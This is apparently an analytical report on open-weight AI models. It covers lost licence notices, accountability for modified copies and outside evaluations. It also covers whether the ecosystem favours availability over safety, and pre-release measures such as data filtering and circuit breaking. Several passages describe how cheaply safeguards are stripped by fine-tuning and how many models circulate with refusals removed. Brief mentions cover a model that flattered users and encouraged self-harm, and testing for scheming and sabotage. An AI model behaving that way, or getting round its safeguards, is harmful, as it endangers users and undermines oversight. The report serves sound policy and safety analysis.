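The permissive licences MIT and Apache 2.0 allow almost any use, but anyone who passes on the work must include the licence text and keep the copyright notice, which names the owner. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked how often people meet these conditions. They traced 124,278 chains, each running from a dataset on Hugging Face to a model trained on it, and then to an application on the code-sharing site GitHub. Their main check covered only the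 chains in which the dataset, model and application all had permissive labels.

| | Number checked | Full licence text | Licence text and copyright notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 74.2% |

Large organisations did no better than amateurs. Among 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most-followed verified organisations on Hugging Face, only seven had both the licence text and the copyright notice. Jewitt and colleagues suspect the cause is the difference in design between GitHub and Hugging Face. GitHub's users normally put a licence file among their other files, while Hugging Face's users choose a licence as a tag on the model card and often add nothing else.

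The few complete notices were rarely passed on. Models kept the dataset's notice in 16 of 58 links with properly documented datasets, and applications kept the model's notice in 121 of 2,104 links (5.75%) with properly documented models. The search matched the exact wording of each notice, ignoring punctuation and capitals, so it would have missed rewritten ones.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger study the same group published in July, followed categories of licence through 232,270 chains. Permissive terms survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while every category with stronger obligations survived less than 7% of the time. Licences written for AI models, which often forbid harmful uses, survived only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has such a licence, but 314 of the 321 applications that used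 it and had a known licence did not keep that category.

These results show how poor the paperwork is, but they do not prove that most of these developers broke a licence. Many applications may contain only an instruction to download a model from Hugging Face, so their developers might not be redistributing the model and might not have to include its notice. Both studies also cover only models with declared training data, about 7% of those on the hub, and the researchers don't know whether the developers of these models are more careful than others.

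Even where a notice had been lost, people could still trace each of these applications to its model, because the researchers found them by searching public code for the models' names. That method doesn't work for a commercial product with private code. Yuskeselieva notes that a hosting company knows which model it runs and may link to the model's licence, but by default doesn't pass the terms on to the service's users.

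### From a name to a remedy

Knowing where a model came from does not settle who is responsible for what it does. For example, one company may train a model, a volunteer may fine-tune it, another may compress it, and a clinic may use the result to sort patients. If the model overlooks urgent cases, each change may have contributed a little. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), responsibility becomes fragmented in such chains because suppliers may keep what they know about risks confidential or not realise they have created one, or because the fault may appear only when several parties' work is combined. The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm, while keeping the regulated organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible.

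Tse and colleagues leave open who should be held accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes, although European guidance already treats anyone who changes a model enough as its provider. Sometimes the people responsible can't be identified. SentinelLABS, for example, could not attribute roughly one-fifth of exposed hosts to anyone.

An original developer may be willing to explain how an altered copy of its model behaves but have little to offer, because its tests apply only to the files it published. *MAIAM* points out that nobody has to evaluate a derivative before people use it, although removing a model's safety training can cost only a few hundred dollars. If an altered copy injures someone, the developer can show that the original refused dangerous requests, but the injured person would learn almost nothing about the copy from this.

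A faulty model is also harder to repair after it has been copied. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) contrasts two releases by OpenAI. The first was reversible, and outside evaluators found after its release that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The second, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, had more than 3 million monthly downloads, and OpenAI could not have recalled it if it had shown the same faults.

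A developer that has published a model and can't control the copies can still be sued, and have to pay, over how it made the model. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books, and a judge approved the settlement in July 2026. The court had held that training on books was fair use, a defence in US copyright law, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. The case concerned how Anthropic had obtained its data, so publishing weights later would have made no difference. Authors also sued Meta, which does publish weights, and a court partly sided with Meta on fair use while other claims continued. The gap in accountability is mainly about what other people do with a model after its release, especially if the person who did the damage is anonymous or has no money.

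### What outsiders can inspect

Open weights also make developers much more accountable for their claims about a model, because anyone with suitable hardware can test the original model against those claims and publish the results without asking the developer's permission.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers and put the model about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. V4 Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6 on a public set of graduate-level science questions (90% to 91%) but fell well behind on CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in other languages (44% to 60%). CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's reported result on the science questions,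 which makes it less likely that a faulty installation caused the difference.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also tested Z.ai's claim that its model's coding ability fell between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On the private programming test, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai had published no results on hacking or safeguards, so CAISI tested both. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step. In another evaluation, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, a difference that someone testing only in English would have missed.

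CAISI is a US government body evaluating Chinese companies' products, so readers have some reason to want a second opinion. Because the weights are open, a laboratory in another country can download the same files and repeat the public tests, but not CAISI's private test, which showed some of the clearest differences.

Outsiders can inspect hosted models too, but some tests need the provider's cooperation. CAISI tested the capabilities of leading American models using versions with some safeguards switched off, which the companies do not offer to the public. With open weights, independent researchers can also study a model's internal workings instead of only reading its answers.

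Courts may find that kind of access useful. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested whether 14 open-weight models had memorised any of 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Each factor is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token. Even if every factor were 90%, *p* would be only about 0.5%, so a model is very unlikely to reproduce a long passage word for word unless it has memorised it. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if *p* was at least 0.1%, and repeated the calculation about every ten characters through each book. Anyone with the weights can obtain the token probabilities, but hosted services often withhold them.

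Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book, which it reproduced almost perfectly from its first few words. Cooper and colleagues say that these results don't clearly favour either side in the copyright cases. They weaken developers' claim that models contain only general patterns, but they also make it harder for authors to sue as a group, since a model may have memorised one author's book and not another's. The researchers add that a court could order a developer to destroy a model that contains an infringing copy. For an open-weight model, such an order could cover the developer's files but probably not most of the downloaded copies.

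Public attention can lead a company to explain itself without a court. In April 2025 Meta entered an "experimental" version of its Llama 4 Maverick in LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. The Decoder (2025) reported that the standard version ranked only 32nd. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said on a podcast that Meta could easily tune a version to rank near the top, and that the released one had no such tuning (quoted in Willison, 2025). Open weights gave everyone a fixed public version to compare with the one Meta had entered, though they were not essential to this discovery, because LMArena ranks hosted models as well.

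None of these outsiders could force a developer to change anything. Tse and colleagues accept that the benefits of scrutiny depend on people having the skills and coordination to act on what they find. Scrutiny also tends to focus on famous original models. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 apply to one version of the files Z.ai published, so someone who downloads a stranger's fine-tuned copy would need new tests.

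## Does the ecosystem put availability and capability first?

Some critics object to particular releases. Others argue that the whole system for sharing open-weight models has its priorities wrong. Their argument has three premises:

1. Copying carries a model's capability along but not the duties attached to it.
2. Developers, hubs and users gain more from uptake and performance than from safety work.
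3. Models spread faster than audits, repairs and rules.

They conclude that the design of the ecosystem ranks availability and capability above safety and accountability.

### Two readings of the conclusion

The critics' conclusion that the ecosystem puts availability and capability first can be read in two ways. On the intended reading, people who could choose otherwise see that the goals conflict and prefer availability and capability, as when a town council votes to put cars ahead of pedestrians. On the unplanned reading, availability and capability take priority when the goals conflict, although nobody decided that they should, as when engineers widen one congested street after another until there is hardly anywhere left to walk.

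The unplanned reading depends on the premises about copying and speed. It needs only a weak version of the premise about gains, that nobody gains enough from safety work to correct the imbalance. If developers did gain enough, they would hold models back until auditors had finished, and hubs would find ways to keep duties attached to the files. The intended reading needs a much stronger version, that people know about the conflict and put their own gain first. Evidence that a company profits from downloads shows that it had a motive, but not that it made this choice. The intended reading depends less on copying and speed, because people could have the wrong priorities even if every copy kept its licence.

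Evidence for either reading must also come from cases where the goals conflict. Publishing a harmless model doesn't reduce safety, so it isn't evidence that one goal ranks above another.

### What copying leaves behind

Even defenders of open weights largely accept the premise about copying. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), signed by more than 270 companies and organisations, supports open weights but acknowledges that developers cannot control them after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. Xu and colleagues' figures on vanishing licence terms are consistent with this, as is the survey *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), in which 36% of people who publish models and 22% of those who use them named missing links from a model to the models it was derived from as an obstacle to tracing.

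However, the premise assumes that a duty existed in the first place. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Although 85% stated a licence, only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy, which lists forbidden uses. Most had permissive licences. Alibaba has written a usage policy for its Qwen models, but neither their model cards nor their licences mention it.

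Even where a policy exists, Chae and colleagues doubt that it binds many people. US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website only links to and users never clearly accepted. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 also grants such broad rights that a separate list of forbidden uses may conflict with it. Laws against fraud and hacking still apply to everyone. But the developers of most of the popular models attached no restrictions on use, so the loss began with the decision to release, before anyone copied the models.

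Defenders reply that hosted models fail too. The breach at Hugging Face is a weak example because, as Commey notes, the model mainly responsible was an internal research model, not an ordinary hosted service. Krikorian (2026), the chief technology officer of Mozilla, objects more broadly in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that a provider can cut off only its own customers, and that the attackers critics fear were never customers. This goes too far, because some people do try to misuse hosted models, and providers can close their accounts. But the argument is fair when applied to attackers who already have a good substitute.

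Hosted models also concentrate power. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, after the company disputed the seriousness of a security flaw. The government could hold Anthropic accountable because it knew whom to confront and could make the company act. But customers who had done nothing wrong also lost access, whereas nobody could have forced every copy of Kimi K3 offline.

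Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects to a few private companies deciding who may work with the best models and which research they may do. Konwinski co-founded Databricks, a software company that signed the open letter. The objection does not refute the premise about copying, but it does show that the duties attached to a hosted model have a drawback, which critics should count when they compare the two arrangements.

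### How much harm a developer counts

Commey's paper also has an expression for what a private developer would maximise:

developer's payoff = π − χ × *J*

Here π (pi) is the developer's profit under a given release policy, and *J* is the total harm to everyone over time, with later harm counting for less. The Greek letter χ (chi) is the share of that harm that the developer takes into account, for example because it might have to pay damages or lose customers. A developer with χ = 1 treats all the harm as its own cost, and one with χ = 0 ignores it. Publishing then pays better than controlled access if

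gain in profit > χ × added harm

Suppose publishing a model would raise the developer's profit by 10 units and add 50 units of harm. The developer gains by publishing if χ is below 0.2. At χ = 0.1, the developer counts only 5 of the 50 units of harm, and other people bear the rest.

Discounting harm to others can also make a developer too restrictive. Suppose a developer would earn 10 units more by keeping a model hosted, but publishing it would prevent 50 units of harm because many more defenders could use it. At χ = 0.1 the developer counts only 5 of those 50 units, so it keeps the model hosted. A low χ therefore favours whichever policy earns more, whether that is publishing or withholding. Commey gives commercial reasons for both. Controlled access protects subscription income and keeps users dependent on the provider, while open release can win adoption, attract complementary products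 and undercut a competitor.

Nobody has measured χ for any developer. It may be low for open weights, because an injured person who can't trace an altered copy is unlikely to sue whoever trained the original. If so, the loss of duties through copying also weakens developers' incentive to prevent harm.

How much developers gain from uptake is less clear than critics suggest. According to a Mozilla report that Krikorian cites, open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect only about 4% of the money. Mozilla is a committed supporter of open source, but this figure does not flatter open models. Much of the gain seems to go to companies that sell chips, rent out computers or build applications. Some developers benefit indirectly. Commey reports that Meta has acknowledged that a widely adopted family of models is good for Meta too.

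### Whether downloads reward safety documentation

Developers might still do more safety work if it won them users. Chae and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing each model's downloads with the number of words related to safety and governance in its model card. Across the 500 cards, popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in word counts. The developer mattered more, with Meta and Google using many more such words than Alibaba's Qwen team.

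An older study seems to contradict this. According to *Learning From the Best* (2026), Jones and colleagues graded model cards from 0 to 5 and found that the 1,000 most-downloaded models scored higher than the bottom 1,000. But they graded documentation in general, and a serious project probably attracts more users and also writes a better model card. Among models that are already popular, Chae and colleagues found no further reward for discussing safety.

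Counting words is a crude test, because a card can mention many dangers without reporting any experiments. The result is consistent with the weak version of premise 2, that users give developers little reason to invest in safety, but it does not show that safer models lose users.

There is even less evidence about hubs. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of language models with their safeguards removed, found that only 16.5% of those it identified on Hugging Face carried the hub's "not for all audiences" label. This suggests light moderation, but doesn't show whether Hugging Face was protecting its traffic, lacked staff or considered most of these models acceptable.

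### What one forum of users wants

The best evidence about users' motives comes from *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026), a study of r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run open models on their own machines. The researchers collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to the end of January 2025, and used software to sort the posts into 56 topics. They selected heavily discussed threads from the 23 relevant topics and from a group of posts that fitted no topic. One researcher then read 134 posts and 2,270 comments and labelled them by theme.

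The table lists eight of the fourteen themes about openness and reasons for using open models, with the number of times each came up.

| Theme | Count |
|---|---|
| Open source, including its meaning and regulation | 314 |
| Building tools and experimenting | 284 |
| Cost | 144 |
| Privacy | 129 |
| Censorship | 34 |
| Reliability and transparency | 28 |
| Independence from companies | 28 |
| Risk | 20 |

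Many members wanted control over the model and their data. One complained that updates to ChatGPT had repeatedly broken working prompts. Another used a model in therapy and needed to keep patients' words private. A third calculated that processing 8 billion tokens cost $20 in electricity at home and $400 from the cheapest online provider. Members also wanted models that did not refuse requests for material such as horror stories and erotic role-play, and some compared a model with safety limits to a knife too dull to cut.

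Risk came up 20 times out of about 1,250. Lee and colleagues conclude that members saw little risk of misuse, and many argued that bad actors would exist with or without open models. But their table is evenly split, with 14 labels for high perceived risk and 14 for low. Their example of high perceived risk, though, concerns companies that sell AI companions rather than dangerous models that anyone can download.

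These users cared about some kinds of safety. They wanted to protect their data and avoid unannounced changes, and two of the threads dealt with malicious code hidden in model files. They said much less about harm to people outside the forum. This supports premise 2 if "safety work" means protecting third parties, but not if it includes protecting the user.

A few comments fit the reading that the ecosystem puts availability first on purpose. Some forum members thought companies were releasing weights partly to make legislation harder, since enforcement "becomes pointless" once the models are out. Members who welcomed this were knowingly choosing availability over rules. But they were guessing at the companies' motives, so their comments are poor evidence of what Meta's managers intended.

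One forum can't show what most users want. Reddit's users are disproportionately young and male, and Lee and colleagues had no demographic data on this forum's members. People who run models at home for pleasure probably differ from a hospital's IT department or a business that pays for Kimi by the token. The researchers also favoured long threads, which may attract the strongest opinions, and people planning a crime are unlikely to discuss it there. The data end in January 2025, well before open-weight models became good at hacking, so members' views of the risk may have changed since.

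### How many models lack safeguards

Models without safeguards make up a small share of the Hugging Face hub, though we might expect them to fill it if users cared mainly about unrestricted performance. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* counts 12,360 repositories connected with removing safeguards, up to March 2026. That is about 0.6% of the hub using Krikorian's total of two million models, or about 0.4% using the 2.9 million it held by July.

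The share depends heavily on which models are counted in the total. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 11,598 such models among just over 700,000 language models, or about 1.7%. Including the hub's other models would lower the share, because many of them do jobs such as sorting images and never had refusals to remove. Searches also miss models whose makers do not advertise the change.

Repository counts don't measure use either, because many repositories get few downloads. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that, in a snapshot from January 2025, models labelled with a task averaged 2,168 downloads and unlabelled models averaged 168. The models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* averaged 15,461 downloads, about seven times the figure for labelled models. A few very popular models raise that average, with even the tenth most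 popular having more than 2.5 million downloads, and the two studies may have counted over different periods. Still, these models' share of downloads could easily be several times their share of repositories.

Downloads do not measure harm either. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend models without safeguards, and classified a quarter of these applications as explicitly malicious. The others could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Defenders can fairly cite the small share of repositories against the claim that the hub consists largely of dangerous models, but it does not address critics' concern that people could do harm with a few capable ones.

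### Whether checking can keep up

The premise about speed is strongest for modified models, which can appear soon after the original's release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in an explainer that people often test these models less rigorously than the originals.

Defenders of openness reply that it speeds up checking. The signatories of the open letter argue that many independent researchers can examine an open model, find its flaws and develop safeguards. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and GLM models show this benefit is real. But outsiders who need to download the weights can't start until everyone else can download them too, so their work shortens the time a model circulates unchecked but can't eliminate it. Some developers now open hosted access days or weeks before publishing the weights, which gives outsiders a little time to examine the model first.

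Rules have been slow partly because officials held them back. US officials repeatedly proposed restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, according to the news site PPC Land, which cites reporting by Axios. One proposal would have allowed American companies to host such models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Other officials stopped all of these efforts because they worried about stifling innovation. This is one of the clearer cases in which officials weighed wider use of AI against a security measure and chose wider use, though they may also have doubted that the measures would work.

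### The dispute of July 2026

The disagreement became very public in July 2026, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and reports spread that the US government might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared the open letter in his first post on X. The letter had 25 signatories at that point, according to Lichtenberg (2026).

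The signatories argue that open weights let organisations use advanced AI without training their own, keep prices down and free customers from depending on one provider. They also say that defenders need models comparable to those attackers have, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They don't want to abolish closed models, and Huang wrote that the world needs both kinds.

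Nvidia has a lot to gain from this position. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) points out that more open models mean more customers for the chips that run them, while big customers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia. Nvidia also publishes its own models. Tom's Hardware found that all the model developers among the first signatories, including Meta and Mistral, already published weights. Replit, which builds its products on other companies' models, told Forlini that Chinese models could push prices down.

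Google and OpenAI signed too, although they earn most of their AI income from hosted models. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a statement on the company's website that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He described those without dangerous capabilities as "a public good" and argued that banning their use by American businesses would do nothing about criminals or hostile governments. He instead supported three measures: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, acting against large-scale distillation of American models, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

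Anthropic also has a commercial interest. It sells access to hosted models, was valued at $965 billion in May and is preparing to go public. Cheap open-weight models threaten that business, and the measures on chips and distillation would slow some of its competitors. Mandatory tests would also apply to Anthropic, though a rich company can afford them more easily than a small one. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Amodei denies that protection from competition was ever the goal.

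Apart from Google and OpenAI, the main companies took the positions you would expect from their business interests, so we can't use those interests to judge who is right. Their disagreement is also narrower than it looked. Amodei accepts that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control, but rejects the idea that they "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. The signatories had been more cautious, writing only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety.

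Their main disagreement is over what to do before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. Amodei wants tests before release to settle whether a model is too dangerous, and gives biology as a field where an attack might take much less time to prepare than a defence. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard works well when people can undo a mistake. With a dangerous open-weight model, people might see the harm only after thousands of them had copies. But a test that blocks a harmless model also causes losses, which are harder to see because nobody can point to the medicine or the security tool that a researcher never built.

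Elizabeth Seger considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *MIT Technology Review Examines Debate Over Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a summary of the magazine's article. Seger works at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a policy institute that sells neither models nor chips. Seger's view carries some weight because Seger (2023), a paper written with many colleagues, had argued that developers should not openly release some highly capable models, at least at first.

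Someone can consistently think that a few companies should not control AI and that the most dangerous models should start out closed. But open weights are only a partial remedy for concentrated power. In a 2023 paper that Lee and colleagues cite, Seger and co-authors observed that most open releases do not share profits or decisions about how the models are developed. A company that switches from a hosted model to Kimi may stop depending on OpenAI but then depend on Moonshot for the next version and on Nvidia for the chips.

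### Which reading survives

The claim that the ecosystem deliberately puts availability and capability first is not true of the whole ecosystem. Many defenders of open weights say they support openness partly because it makes AI safer. They may be wrong, but someone who believes this is not ranking safety below availability. CSET similarly notes that two people who both put safety first can reach opposite conclusions about open models. There are exceptions, such as the officials who stopped the restrictions and the forum members who hoped to put models beyond the reach of the law, but none of them set priorities for everyone else.

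The reading that nobody planned these priorities holds, but only for models capable enough to do serious harm. The developer of such a model gains little from delaying its release, most users want a model that works, and outside testers start work late. Each can act reasonably and still leave nobody answerable for what copies of the model do. This reading supports the critics more on availability than on capability, because companies with hosted models are also racing to make them more capable. Axios reported that, in the same week as Amodei's statement, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, asked the US government to help develop tools to deliberately pace development of the most advanced AI.

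Calling the ecosystem's priorities "unplanned" is becoming less accurate. When Meta's first Llama model spread in 2023, people could say they had not foreseen the consequences. By 2026, the companies defending open weights were acknowledging in writing that nobody could recall weights after release. Nobody may have chosen at the start to put availability and capability first, but developers who release a very capable model without testing it now know that they are leaving the consequences to chance.

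## What developers can do before the weights are public

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can retrain the model, delay the release or offer the model only as a hosted service. After publication, the developer can influence other people's copies only through what it built into the files, and anyone with the files can change them. Developers have four main ways to reduce the risk before release.

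| Measure | What it improves | What it costs | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering hazardous material from training data | Capability: users can extract less that is dangerous. | Capability: the model loses some useful knowledge too. | Fairly good for biology in small models, poor for hacking |
| Safeguards meant to survive further training | Capability: dangerous abilities take more work to extract. | Capability: some methods make the model worse at unrelated tasks. | Weak |
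| Outside testing | Accountability: other people can check the developer's claims in time. | Speed of diffusion: everyone waits for the testers. | Good for measuring capability, weak for changing decisions |
| Staged release | Speed of diffusion: chosen defenders start first. Accountability: the developer can still withdraw the model. | Availability: other users have to wait. | Weak, with few cases |

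### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model trained to refuse a question may still contain the answer, and further training can bring it out. Developers can try to prevent this by keeping the model from learning the answer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and filtering the training data to remove biology text that might help someone make a weapon.

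Their filter worked in two stages. The researchers had an AI model list key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, then searched the training text for those terms. About 92% of documents contained too few of them to need further checking. A small program trained on 198,184 labelled examples could then check the remaining documents and keep the harmless ones. This took about 0.83% of the computing power used to train the model.

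The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed everything the keyword search had flagged, which was 8.42% of the main training text and 9.36% of a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training. A milder version used the second stage on the final set and removed only 4.96% of it. The second-stage program classified nearly half of what the keywords caught in the final set as harmless, so a keyword search alone can discard a lot of ordinary science.

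The researchers tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard set, against 25% for guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss on tests of unrelated knowledge, common sense and reading.

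The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what the filtering had removed, using up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected only by safeguards added afterwards. In the risk framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences now available.

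The test was small by an attacker's standards, though. It took 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, which would cost about $90 to rent from GMI Cloud. O'Brien and colleagues went further than any earlier study they compared theirs with, but their result doesn't show what a state agency or a rich criminal group could do.

Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information at the time of use. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and a filtered model answered them well when given the relevant abstract. The researchers point out that the model adds less in such cases, because a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves. That is fair for a single fact in a single abstract, but less reassuring for a task that requires finding and combining many papers, which the study did not test.

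The result also might not hold for much larger models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights as the models in the experiment. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a 2026 paper with the same lead authors as *Deep Ignorance* (Casper and O'Brien), raises the question of whether models that learn more from each example need more extensive filtering. A large model might also infer dangerous facts from harmless ones. The paper notes that OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss was ineffective, but developers publish so little about how much they filter that it is hard to tell why some attempts succeed and others fail.

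Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data appeals to people who value availability, because anyone can still download the model. It does little for accountability unless the developer says what it removed. Filtering also has to begin early, so the developer may learn only at the end of a long training run that a filter didn't work, and have to start again.

### Why hacking is harder to filter out

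Moonshot tried a similar measure against hacking before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the company had removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid about a sixth of the improvement, and the published model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

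Part of the reason may be that Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so anything K3 had already learned about attacks was presumably still there. Casper and colleagues also list a more general difficulty among their open questions, which is that attack and defence in software rely on much the same skills. Someone repairing a program has to find the flaw first, so a model that can't find flaws is of little use to them. The 9.5-point difference may therefore also have made the model less useful to defenders.

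Models can also learn to hack by practising. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from later training. Z.ai wrote that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Its score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can attack well-defended software, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Z.ai had rewarded the model for finding flaws, but had not set out to make it so much better at exploiting them.

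Filtering the original training documents would probably have done little to limit a skill acquired this way. Z.ai could have left out the hacking exercises, but the model would then have been somewhat less able to find flaws for defenders, and practice at ordinary programming might still have improved its hacking. The evidence that filtering limits hacking ability is weak, and it suggests that filtering slows progress slightly.

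### Safeguards meant to survive further training

Some researchers try to build safeguards into the weights so that removing them takes more effort than it is worth. Casper and colleagues say that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make harmful changes difficult. *Deep Ignorance* reviews earlier methods and finds that people could consistently undo them within several hundred training steps.

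Making safeguards harder to remove helps less than it seems to, because once one team has removed them and published the altered model, everyone else can download it. A safeguard that stops thousands of amateurs may make little difference if the most capable person who wants to remove it still can.

Circuit breaking is a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of a hazardous topic, instead of only training it to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues found that it works well in combination with filtering. A model that had only been filtered could use a dangerous passage it was given, while one that also had circuit breaking usually could not. However, no combination they tried withstood every test. They also tried training a model on false information about hazardous biology, but by their measure this often left it with more hazardous knowledge than filtering alone did.

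Safeguards can fail by accident too. A company that fine-tunes a model on harmless business documents may weaken its refusals without noticing. Tse and colleagues warn that the usual tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are, so a developer should be less certain of its estimate of the remaining risk for an open-weight model than for a hosted one.

Other ideas are at an earlier stage. A developer could train dangerous abilities into a separate part of the model and leave that part out of the release, but researchers have shown this only at small scale. Encrypting the weights so that the model runs only with permission might restore some control, but it would make the model less available, and nobody has demonstrated it on a leading model. Developers can also publish a filter alongside the weights. Anyone can switch it off, but an honest company building a product may want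 to use it.

### Testing by outsiders

Outside testing helps make a model safer only if the developer gets the results while it can still act on them and is willing to do so.

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the American AI company tested its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small before release. The company ran its own tests and commissioned a study of what the models could do after worst-case fine-tuning, much as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. It also gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI looked for harm to vulnerable users such as children and people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI, the non-profit behind the *Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested the model's hacking ability and its knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for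 scheming and sabotage by the model.

In the company's own tests, both models were in line with other open-weight models, and it concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk to what those models already posed. This is a judgement of marginal risk, and its weakness is that the baseline rises with every release. Thinking Machines Lab partly recognises this. It says that not advancing the dangerous frontier is "important but not sufficient", and it also asked whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make existing dangers easier to exploit.

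The work was easier because Inkling was not among the most capable models. A developer whose model is well ahead of other open-weight models can't offer the same reassurance. In Z.ai's own tests, for example, GLM-5.3 scored more than 20 points higher on ExploitBench than Kimi K3, which had come out a month earlier.

Governments can also test a model before its weights are released, if the developer leaves them time. Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the weights as not yet released, so the two governments had results within that gap. On 41 ExploitBench tasks, K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome. The best closed models, tested with their safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average, according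 to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

That was good reason to worry less about K3, but only about K3 as tested in July. The testers could not have stopped the release if the result had been alarming. Moonshot, Thinking Machines Lab and OpenAI all published their models after outsiders tested them, and perhaps they were right to, given what the tests found. But these cases can't show whether a bad result would have led a developer to hold back a model.

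### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. It planned to use that time to test and strengthen its controls. At first, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Wider hosted access followed before the weights came out.

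*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai publicly gave safety as its reason for delaying open weights. A researcher at Concordia AI said this was, as far as they knew, the first time a Chinese laboratory had done so. Z.ai said it had added a system to screen risky requests, another to monitor what the model was doing, and further training to make the model reject malicious tasks. Only the effects of that training carry over to downloaded copies.

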